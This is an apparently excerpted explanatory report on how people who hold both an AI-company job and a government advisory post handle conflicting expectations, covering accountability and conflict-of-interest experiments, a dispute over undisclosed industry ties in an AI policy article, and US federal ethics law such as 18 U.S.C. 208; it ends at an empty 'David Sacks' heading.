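| Expected audience | Views, thoughts first | Views, ratings first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first |
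|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people wrote down their thoughts first, their views moved about 0.7 points towards an audience they knew was liberal and about 0.4 points towards one they knew was conservative. People who didn't know their audience's views hardly moved, but their thinking was modestly more balanced, apparently because they were trying to foresee objections from either side. Their average score of 2.05 was still well below the score for seeing merit in both sides.

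People who rated the policies before they had time to think barely shifted towards a known audience's views, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be automatic. Those who did shift seem to have done so because they spent the thinking time imagining how the other person saw the issue. Once committed to their ratings, people who expected to defend them produced more one-sided thoughts than those who were anonymous.

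The chair of a committee therefore has to decide whether to have members record their positions before their employers contact them. Members who do so are less likely to drift towards the employer's view, but they may then spend the meeting defending what they wrote. The chair can at least avoid adding to the problem by not saying which draft the government prefers. Members then won't know the chair's views, although the researcher will still know what her director thinks.

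The experiment offered no promotions or shares, and the audience was a stranger, so professionals answering to people who matter to them may well adjust more. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. Other experiments that the National Academies summarize found that accountability can make people pay more attention to evidence against their beliefs, but can also make them defensive and more inclined to persist with a failing course of action.

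Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that some people deliberately shift their views towards what they take to be the centre of opinion, while others do so without realising it. He also described "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their original view once the audience has gone. An adviser who shifts in this way might sincerely recommend the narrow draft in June and wonder in September why she did.

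### Two audiences who disagree

A person with a dual role often has two known audiences that want opposite things. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, created this situation in an experiment on free trade. Some participants read strong arguments on both sides, while others read strong arguments on one side and weak ones on the other. Some then expected their views to stay anonymous, some expected to justify them to supporters of free trade, and others expected to justify them to both supporters and opponents.

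People thought in the most complex way when they had read strong arguments on both sides and expected to face both audiences. They tried to build a position that took account of the conflicting views. But participants also passed the decision to someone else, put it off or tried to leave the situation. They were willing to spend more time and effort on escaping when they would otherwise have to face two audiences who disagreed.

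On a committee, an adviser who faces opposed audiences may think better if they have good arguments to work with and no easy way out. If the same adviser can ask for another month or suggest that a subcommittee decide, they may do so. The theory of Gross and colleagues largely leaves out this kind of avoidance. Under their rules, a moral person avoids both expectations in only four of the 16 situations, and the other two types do so in only one, always because neither expectation has any force. In the experiment, people tried to escape demands that clearly had force.

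In *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of government agencies in seven countries, including Australia, Britain and Sweden. Almost all answered to several important audiences, but only about half thought those audiences wanted conflicting things. Likewise, a person with two posts does not necessarily have a role conflict.

Agency heads who perceived a conflict cultivated outside supporters more. They and their ministries also had more contact and took in more information before deciding, and the ministries exercised tighter control. This fits the finding that opposed audiences make people think harder, although a survey can't establish whether the perceived conflict or the behavior came first. Schillemans and colleagues also describe earlier case studies with worse outcomes. In some, a leader tried to please every audience and produced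 a watered-down compromise that satisfied none. In others, a leader put one demand above everything else, which could end in disaster.

### Responses open to someone with a dual role

Conforming, compromising and avoiding are broad categories. An adviser who also works for an AI company has more specific options, which vary considerably in how visible they are to other people.

| Response | What an observer would see | What it costs the public body |
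|---|---|---|
| Separate the roles | Different working days, devices and files; no talk of one job while doing the other | Knowledge from the company that the adviser may no longer use |
| Disclose | An entry in a register, or a statement at the start of a meeting | Little time, but colleagues must decide how far to discount the advice |
| Recuse | An empty chair, and a note in the minutes | The adviser's expertise on that matter, and someone's time to settle what the recusal covers |
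| Stay silent | An adviser who attends and says nothing unusual | Advice that it doesn't know it is missing; others may take silence for agreement |
| Soften advice in advance | A moderate, well-argued paper | A weaker recommendation that looks like the adviser's full opinion |
| Renegotiate expectations | Letters or a meeting between the adviser, the employer and the public body | Time, and perhaps a narrower role for the adviser |
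| Leave one post | A resignation | The adviser, if the public post goes; up-to-date knowledge of the industry, if the company post goes |

Silence and softening deserve the most suspicion because they are easy for the adviser and very hard for anyone else to detect. The researcher might first write that companies should report every break-in within a week, then change this to a yearly summary before sending the paper because she can imagine the director's reaction. The chair receives a sensible proposal and has no reason to ask about an earlier version, and the director never had to ask for the change. If she shifted her view while thinking about him, as participants did in the 1989 experiment, she may not see the change as a concession.

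Recusal is much easier to check, but it suits decisions about one company better than rules for the whole industry. If the researcher recused herself from the incident rule, she would have little left to do on the committee.

Renegotiation is the only response in the table meant to change the expectations themselves. Merton argued that people will keep pressing their own demands on someone as long as they don't know that the demands contradict each other. Once they find out, resolving the contradiction becomes their job as well. The researcher could write to her director and the chair together, quoting what each has asked of her and proposing that she speak only for herself. Either may refuse, and the director will dislike seeing his request in writing, but both will then know that their requests conflict.

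Most people give up more by leaving a post than by any other option, though some trustees of AI companies have left because of new posts. Leaving immediately removes one group of people whose expectations they faced, but they may still have shares, friendships or the hope of going back.

### What dual-role holders report

People who have held a company job and a government post at the same time seem to have published almost nothing about how they handled a particular conflict. The closest they have come is explaining their decisions to take the posts or what they expected. In his announcement, Christiano gave his reasons for joining the OpenAI board, and Lourie said she expected no conflicts at the Pentagon. Such statements are a useful record of what people intended, but they can't show what happened when a difficult decision came up.

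The closest research is about people from different sectors who make rules together. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) draws on Leibowicz's own work on two projects at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded and that also includes media and civil society groups. One project oversaw a Facebook contest to detect deepfakes, and the other wrote voluntary guidance on AI-generated media. Leibowicz reviewed that experience and then interviewed 13 people from organisations in the projects and 10 government policymakers. She thought interviewees were more open with her because she was a practitioner.

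Several of the people Leibowicz approached declined because of constraints from their employers. This is a serious problem for any study of dual roles, because the people whose employers restrict them most are the least likely to appear in the results, and they probably have the sharpest conflicts.

An adviser who writes about two posts she still holds knows that her manager and the committee's chair may both read her account, so she has the same reasons to soften it as she had to soften her advice. She also can't report a shift in her views that she didn't notice.

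Even a frank account covers only the conflict that its author felt. King (1972), in *Role Pressures, Personality Characteristics and Extent of Job Satisfaction*, compared what 20 school superintendents in Newfoundland expected of themselves with what two board members, a business manager and three principals expected of each of them. Superintendents who differed more from their board members were more satisfied with their jobs, although King had assumed that a wider gap would go with lower satisfaction. Gross and colleagues, who relied on what superintendents perceived, had found that conflicts over hiring, promotion, pay and budgets went with low satisfaction.

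King's result comes from only 20 superintendents and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that someone can differ sharply from a role sender and feel no discomfort. Documents would therefore be a useful check on what people report. A draft the researcher saved before her director's email arrived would be better evidence of her original opinion than her memory of it.

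## How a private interest bends judgement, and what disclosure does

A saved draft can show that an adviser's opinion changed, but not why. If someone suggests that her shares influenced the change, she will probably deny it sincerely, but research on conflicts of interest suggests that such denials can be wrong.

### Moral seduction

One explanation comes from accounting. American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to hire an independent auditor to check their accounts, but each company chooses and pays its auditor and can switch to another the next year. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after revealing that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose the overstatement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006)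 that most auditors who give in to a conflict are not corrupt. They used the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures to slant one's conclusions, which most professionals don't notice.

Selective scrutiny is part of the process. People who want to reach a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. The researcher might spend an evening finding flaws in a study that favours the broad draft of the incident rule, and ten minutes on one that favours the narrow draft. Every flaw she finds could be real, so she would feel she had been rigorous.

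People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors are in this position, because the client draws up the accounts and the auditor only judges whether they comply with the rules. An adviser whose employer hands her draft wording for a regulation is in the same position.

Small concessions can then lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes a little too far, and objecting would raise the question of why last year's accounts were acceptable. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it, and by the fourth year both are covering up. Objecting always means a certain, immediate loss of income and goodwill, while staying quiet only risks disgrace later. Moore and colleagues offered this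 as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

If a private interest can bias judgement unconsciously, sincere denials prove little. In 2000 the chairman of an accountants' committee told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that auditors "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". The commissioners were looking for an email or memo in which an auditor admitted slanting an audit, and the industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had produced one. Moore and colleagues replied that an unconsciously biased auditor has no corrupt intention to write down.

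That reply is reasonable, but it leaves an honest adviser with no way to clear her name, because a lack of evidence against her does not count in her favour. It also makes the theory almost impossible to test on a single case. A better test is to give similar people different interests and compare their judgements.

### Auditors and agents

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments of this kind. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They read the same five invented cases, in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor.

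Auditors assigned to work for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a case in every five. Still, the only thing that assigned these roles was a line of text, and the auditors had no fee at stake and no real client to disappoint. They had reason to be careful, because the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen.

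The second experiment tested whether people can drop a bias when they have a reason to. It put 112 members of the public into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side. Then they gave the experimenters a valuation that neither side would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

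The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Someone who honestly tried to correct for a bias she had underestimated this badly would hardly change her answer.

Some agents received a flat fee, others a share of their side's gains, and others the chance of future business from their client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In the third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and a gap remained between the average valuations, which were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a partisan affected private beliefs more than money did. The experiments can't show that money doesn't matter, because the payments were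 tiny and the samples were small. The second experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay. But the experiments do show that people can become biased without any financial stake. If the researcher sold her shares, she would still spend most of her week looking at incidents from her employer's side.

### The coin-jar experiment

A common remedy is to have advisers disclose their conflicts so that listeners can allow for them. This works only if listeners know how far to discount the advice and advisers don't respond by giving worse advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found problems with both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in full.

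In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

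In all three groups, estimators earned more the closer their guess was to the true value, up to $5 if it was within 50 cents. In one group, advisers' pay also depended on the accuracy of the estimator's guess, and the estimator knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these groups were not told about the conflict. In the other, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed how the adviser was paid. Advisers in all three groups could also earn up to $2 for the accuracy of their own private guess.

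The table shows the averages. The average jar held $18.16.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
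| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the average advice and the average guess grew from $3.35 to $6.02. But this extra discount of $2.67 didn't make up for the extra exaggeration, and their errors grew.

The average guess of $18.14 under disclosure was close to the true value only by coincidence. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice raised the average towards the true value even as individual guesses got worse. The undervaluing also made the results for pay less clear. When guesses were measured against the true values, the changes in earnings after disclosure narrowly missed statistical significance. They became significant when Cain measured guesses against what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth.

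A second experiment in the dissertation avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds, and in the later rounds everyone learned the previous house's sale price. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested between $204,000 and $205,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000.

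In a 2019 study, the behavioural scientist Sunita Sah replicated the main house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). She also found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. The effects on the estimators they advised were less clear. Neither study found much sign that disclosure made estimates higher or less accurate, but the pooled data showed that estimators earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict.

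### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. One is moral licence, in which an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which she expects the listener to discount her advice and inflates it to compensate.

Suppose the researcher privately thinks the broad draft would be a manageable nuisance for companies, but after declaring her shares, she tells the committee that it is unworkable. She may feel entitled to put her employer's case strongly because everyone now knows where she stands (moral licence). Or she may expect the committee to discount what she says, and exaggerate to compensate (strategic exaggeration). The coin-jar results can't separate these causes, because both would lead advisers to give higher estimates.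 Cain and colleagues later examined each cause in the 2011 article.

The difference matters to a committee chair. If members exaggerate because they expect to be doubted, asking for the evidence behind their claims makes this harder. If they feel that disclosure has given them licence to be biased, they need a reminder that declaring an interest hasn't ended their duty to be impartial.

Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust advice less but follow it more. In one, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it. Passengers didn't want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was biased.

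This pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else. In another experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice after the adviser disclosed a conflict, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it. A committee secretary could therefore read out members' interests before the discussion, and members could vote in private.

Disclosing a conflict can also make an adviser sound more expert. Sah describes recordings of consultations in which surgeons diagnosed prostate cancer. Among patients whose surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 71% chose surgery, against 26% of the others. The surgeons may have differed in other ways, but a randomised experiment with videos found a smaller effect in the same direction, 74% against 65%. Similarly, an adviser who discloses that she works for a leading AI company also advertises her expertise.

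### When disclosure helps

Advisers in the coin-jar and house-price experiments could not avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned exactly how many were filled in. They then advised someone who could see only nine of them and who earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the right number. In the first experiment, all advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. In the second, they could choose between those terms and a payment of $5 if the estimate was accurate.

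| | No disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable** | | |
| Average advice above the true number | 29 dots | 92 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 27.5% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable** | | |
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice above the true number | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Accurate estimates | 14% | 35% |

When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, disclosure backfired, as before. When they could avoid it, many turned it down because they would have had to disclose it, and the advice improved greatly. Those who turned it down earned less on average, and most gave an ethical reason for their choice.

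A third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% accepted the conflict, but only 16% did when they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well, with 24% (20 of 85) accepting, perhaps because the experimenters told the other person whenever an adviser chose to say nothing. But compulsory disclosure did not improve the advice of those who accepted the conflict, which was 146 dots too high on average with disclosure and 144 without.

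Disclosure rules are therefore most useful before someone acquires an interest. A government could tell a prospective adviser that it will publish any consulting fees or new shareholdings, and she might then decline them. It can't expect this to deter someone it appoints because she already works for an AI company. She could sell her shares, but to avoid the rest of the conflict she would have to give up the job that made her useful.

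### From students to senior advisers

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, and the payments were a few dollars. A senior adviser may have shares worth millions, a reputation to protect and years of dealings with the same officials.

Experience doesn't seem to offer much protection. The auditors in the 2010 study averaged five years in the profession, and neither age nor experience affected the results. Research described by Carnegie Mellon University found that doctors and financial planners were biased when judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own field. The effect of large holdings is harder to assess, because they create a stronger temptation but the adviser and everyone else are also more likely to notice it. Experiments with $5 payments can't show which effect is larger.

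Reputation is the best reason to expect senior people to behave better. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) discuss experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation or when the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew a narrow range containing the right answer and often gave advice outside it. By contrast, a doctor who recommends a doubtful treatment can usually believe, or at least say, that it was the best choice.

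The objection also applies to the dot experiments, in which advisers knew the exact number, so any exaggeration was a lie. AI policy is closer to the doctor's situation. If the committee adopts the narrow draft, nobody will announce afterwards whether that was the right answer, and the researcher can defend her advice for years. Concern for her reputation will discourage her from making false statements about the incident log, but it may do little to correct a sincere but slanted view of which incidents matter.

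Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations at stake, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a government that needs someone who has tested a frontier model has few people to choose from. Patients have a similar problem. Sah describes a trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, in which some of about 1,900 patients received a letter about their doctor's financial ties before an appointment. The letter made patients better informed, but had no significant effect on their trust or on missed and cancelled appointments.

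Professional norms may matter more than seniority. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where a profession's norms put the client first, and worsened it where they favoured self-interest. Cain and Banker think some of this evidence again concerns deliberate lying. People who advise governments on AI come from companies, universities and campaign groups, and share no professional code on whose interests come first. The voting records of committees that advise on new drugs, whose members may have real money at stake, are a closer comparison than any of these experiments.

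### Unlisted affiliations in an AI policy article

In September 2024, seventeen researchers argued in a short article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt measures that commit them heavily. The article listed only the authors' university and research institute affiliations.

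Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reported that five of the seventeen also had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. They named Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. They listed roles as vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founder of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, companies that future AI regulation might affect. They argued that the omission fell short of ethical standards for research, that policymakers might read the article very differently if they knew about these ties, and that industries such as tobacco had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

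In October 2024 a note was added to the article, stating that several authors had affiliations not listed there and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies. The authors do not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism. All five also co-wrote a 20-author follow-up in the journal *Science*, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

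It is fair to complain about the omission, but it doesn't show that anyone's interests shaped the argument. Twelve of the authors were not on Casper and colleagues' list. One of them, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, had co-written a book with Sayash Kapoor that criticised policy based on speculative estimates of AI risk, so people can evidently reach similar views without those ties. The article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which companies might find burdensome, although Casper and colleagues noted that it gave regulators no particular role in either.

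Naming the companies might not have changed many readers' minds. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a vague warning, much like the October note, that the source of the suggestion might be trying to influence them. Others read whether the source wanted their answers to be higher or lower. Neither warning significantly reduced the suggestion's influence. Experts may be no better at correcting for bias. Lab Manager's *Study* reports an experiment in which most peer reviewers did not change their assessment of a paper after learning about its authors' conflicts.

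An official who knows which companies are involved can give the article less weight. She can also check what those companies have said about a bill and ask someone with no stake in it to review the same evidence.

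## United States law for officials who keep private interests

Section 208 of title 18, the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for officials to work on certain government matters in which they have a financial interest. The law can therefore stop someone with a private interest from shaping a decision, whereas naming an author's companies only helps an official decide how much weight to give an article.

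Whether officials violate section 208 depends on what they own, whom they have ties to and what they worked on. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a private interest changed a decision or that the official made any money. This avoids the problem with auditors, whose sincere denials of bias proved little.

Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it an offence for someone in the executive branch to participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" while knowing that they, or certain people and organisations connected with them, have a financial interest in it. Federal regulations add that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. The offence requires all of these elements.

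### The elements of the offence

Section 208 applies to executive branch officers and employees, including those who are temporary, part-time or unpaid. It doesn't apply to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

Giving advice counts as participation, so an adviser can't avoid the law by leaving the final decision to someone else. Directly supervising a subordinate's work on the matter also counts. Under the eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it doesn't determine the outcome. Being formally responsible for an office, or knowing what it is doing, isn't enough. The 2009 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* gives the example of a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a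 company under investigation. She may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire, because that is peripheral to the case.

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. Some particular matters involve specific parties, such as the two sides of a contract. Others, called matters of general applicability, affect a whole class without naming anyone in it. Section 208 covers both kinds, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. The table pairs examples from the regulations with likely equivalents in AI policy.

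| Kind of matter | Example in the regulations | Likely equivalent in AI | Does section 208 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular matter involving specific parties | Awarding a contract for staff training | Buying one developer's model | Yes |
| Particular matter of general applicability | A rule only for meat-packing plants | An incident-reporting rule only for AI developers | Yes |
| Broad policy | A change to safety rules for all employers | A rule on how all employers may use AI | No |

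A single project can include some work that section 208 covers and some that it doesn't. The 2009 regulations treat a proposal for broad health care reform as outside section 208, but they treat a part of it that limits drug prices as a particular matter, because that part focuses on pharmaceutical companies. By the same reasoning, an official who owns shares in an AI developer could help write a national AI strategy and withdraw only from discussions of what developers must do. The Pentagon said that appointees like Linda Lourie took part only in broad policy discussions, which section 208 generally allows. Broad policy is hard to separate from particular matters in AI, because so few companies build the most capable models that a general discussion of computing power or export controls can quickly narrow to a handful of them.

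The effect on the financial interest must also be direct and predictable. It is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the interest, and predictable if there is a real possibility of an effect. The size of the gain or loss doesn't matter. The eCFR describes an employee who owns most of a small computer company and is about to judge bids for a library search system. The employee must stay out if the company bids, but may take part if only a competitor does, because any effect on the company would then be indirect and speculative.

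Officials who own shares in a company must consider its finances as well as its share price. According to *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Ethics, the federal agency that oversees these rules, an effect on a company's financial interests counts as an effect on its shareholders' interests. In the invented incident-rule case, nobody can predict the broad draft's effect on the share price of the researcher's employer, but preparing the extra reports would certainly cost the company money.

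### Other people's interests

Officials must also treat the financial interests of some other people and organisations as their own. These imputed interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job or has arranged one. The law does not impute the interests of a close friend or an adult child.

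Imputed interests matter a great deal for people with dual roles. If the researcher's committee were federal and she served on it as a government employee, she could still have a conflict under section 208 after selling all her shares, because her employer's financial interests would count as hers.

An official who sits unpaid on a nonprofit's board is also treated as sharing the nonprofit's financial interests. In one of the eCFR's examples, an Education Department employee who sits unpaid on a charity's board must stay out of the review of its grant application, although the employee has nothing to gain personally. Paul Christiano owns no OpenAI shares, but if his government post makes him a federal employee, the OpenAI Foundation's financial interests count as his while he is a director. An industry-wide testing standard could be a particular matter focused on AI developers, and without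 a waiver he would have to stay out of it if it would directly and predictably affect the foundation's finances.

### Recusal and divestiture

An official who would otherwise break section 208 can stay out of the matter, sell the interest, rely on an exemption or get a waiver. The simplest option is to stay out, which the eCFR calls recusal. Most employees don't have to put a recusal in writing, but the eCFR says that a record is often prudent. Without one, an official may later find it hard to prove that the recusal took place. A senior official should also tell subordinates about the recusal, so that they don't raise the matter.

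Recusal stops being practical when it covers most of someone's job. In another of the eCFR's examples, an Air Force employee with $33,778 of stock in an aircraft engine manufacturer is being considered for promotion to a job developing a new fighter plane. The agency can make selling the stock a condition of the promotion. It can also require someone to give up a board seat, even an unpaid one at a nonprofit. An official whose main task is to buy or test frontier models would have much the same problem if they held a stake in a developer, because there are so few developers.

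An employee whose agency orders a sale normally gets no more than 90 days to complete it, and all the restrictions apply until the sale is complete. The sale may produce a large tax bill, so the government offers a certificate of divestiture, which lets the seller postpone capital gains tax by putting the proceeds into permitted investments, such as Treasury securities or diversified funds. The employee must obtain the certificate before selling.

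The tax code doesn't give this benefit to special government employees, the temporary appointees who may keep outside work. This is odd, because they are more likely than full-time officials to arrive with a company stake they would rather not sell.

### Listed and unlisted shares

Small holdings are often exempt, but only if the shares are publicly traded. Suppose two officials each own $20,000 of shares in an AI developer and have no other tie to it, but only the first official's shares trade on a stock exchange. The limits in the table come from the exemptions in part 2640 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

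| The matter | Limit for listed shares | $20,000 of listed shares | $20,000 of unlisted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract with the developer | $15,000 in all affected companies | Must stay out | Must stay out |
| Approval of a rival's product that would clearly cost the developer sales | $25,000 in all affected companies | May take part | Must stay out |
| A rule for all AI developers | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies | May take part | Must stay out |

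The exemption therefore helps only the first official, and only in two of the three matters. The second official could take part only with a waiver or after selling the shares. Under the ethics office's guide, shares without a public market don't qualify for these exemptions "regardless of their value", so the result would be the same with $200 of unlisted shares.

A likely reason is that anyone can check the price of a listed share and its owner can usually sell it the same day. An unlisted share may have no reliable price, and its owner may need the company's permission to sell. The distinction has large consequences in AI because start-ups often pay their staff in unlisted shares and venture capital funds buy them. Even in a listed company, stock options don't qualify for the exemptions until the owner uses them to buy shares.

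Officials must add their spouse's and minor children's holdings to their own and keep track of the price. If the first official's shares rose to $26,000, she would have to stop work on the rule for developers, sell some shares or seek a waiver. The ethics office raised the limit for contracts and other matters involving specific parties from $5,000 to $15,000 in 2002, according to its summary, *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). In August 2026, its list of rulemaking activity, *Public Participation Opportunities*, showed no plan to change the exemptions.

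The rules are looser for investment funds. An official may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund and still work on matters affecting the companies in it. For funds that concentrate on one sector, the combined limit is $50,000 for all funds in that sector. An official with $100,000 in a diversified fund that includes an AI developer can therefore take part in decisions that a colleague with a single unlisted share in the developer could not.

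### Two kinds of waiver

For larger interests, the law allows two kinds of individual waiver. To get the first, under section 208(b)(1), the employee must describe the matter and fully disclose the interest to the official responsible for the appointment. Before the employee takes part in the matter, that official must then determine in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the employee's work.

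Section 208(b)(3) waivers are available only to special government employees on federal advisory committees. The appointing official reviews the person's financial disclosure and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict. This allows the government to accept a serious conflict to get rare expertise, whereas a (b)(1) waiver requires a finding that the interest is unlikely to affect the official's work.

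In both cases, the person who grants the waiver usually belongs to the organisation that wanted the appointee. Agencies must consult the Office of Government Ethics beforehand when practicable and send it a copy of the waiver, but they don't need its approval. The public can also request a copy, although the agency may remove some information. Neither kind of waiver requires the independent review of an expert's work that the National Academies chapter recommended in such cases.

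### The appearance rule

An engineer who left an AI company last month and sold all her shares has no financial interest in it, so section 208 no longer applies to her. But if her new government job is to test that company's model, many people would doubt her impartiality. A separate regulation, section 2635.502 of title 5, deals with such doubts. Violating it can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

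Under the regulation, employees should consider whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question their impartiality in a matter involving specific parties. It lists certain relationships, including those with members of the employee's household, business partners, a close relative's employer, organisations in which the employee is active and anyone the employee has worked for in the past year. Employees should use the same process for other ties that might raise doubts. In one example, a Defense Department official leads tests of a jet engine, and the official's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. Friendship isn't on the list, but the official could reasonably conclude that people would question the official's role in the tests.

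An agency can still authorise the employee to take part if the government's interest in having them involved outweighs the doubts. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee has and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. In AI testing, the shortage of experts will often favour authorisation. Once authorised, the employee cannot recuse themselves over the same appearance problem.

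The regulation also makes an employee's reputation for honesty irrelevant to the decision. This fits the evidence that people with a conflict of interest can be biased without knowing it.

Its main limitation is that it covers only matters involving specific parties. The eCFR gives the example of a Labor Department employee helping to draft safety legislation that would impose costs on his or her spouse's employer. The employee may continue because the legislation affects every employer with five or more staff. Likewise, the engineer might have to leave work on her old company's model to a colleague for a year but could still help write the rules for every AI developer, and those rules could matter far more to the company.

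### Special government employees

A special government employee performs temporary duties, full time or occasionally, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Spread over a year, that is two and a half days a week, or half of an ordinary working week. The designation suits someone who wants to divide their time evenly between the government and a company, but doing so uses all 130 days.

An employee's status depends on how many days the agency expects them to work, so exceeding the limit after an honest underestimate differs from planning to ignore it. Eight members of Congress summarised the guidance on counting days in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). A day counts if the government pays the employee for it or if the employee performs more than minimal duties that day. The employee's location does not matter, so an hour-long policy call from a company's office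 in California would probably count as a day.

The basic prohibition in section 208 also covers special government employees. Apart from the (b)(3) waiver for advisory committee members, their advantages come from other rules. The best known is their exemption from section 209, which prohibits private employers from paying federal officials for government work. Section 209 also exempts anyone the government doesn't pay. A company can therefore keep someone on full salary during the days they spend advising the government.

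Many special government employees also disclose their finances confidentially, while senior full-time officials generally file public reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure*, officials who file publicly do so within 30 days of appointment and then by 15 May each year. The agency's ethics staff can check confidential reports for conflicts, but journalists and rival companies can't see them.

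### David Sacks

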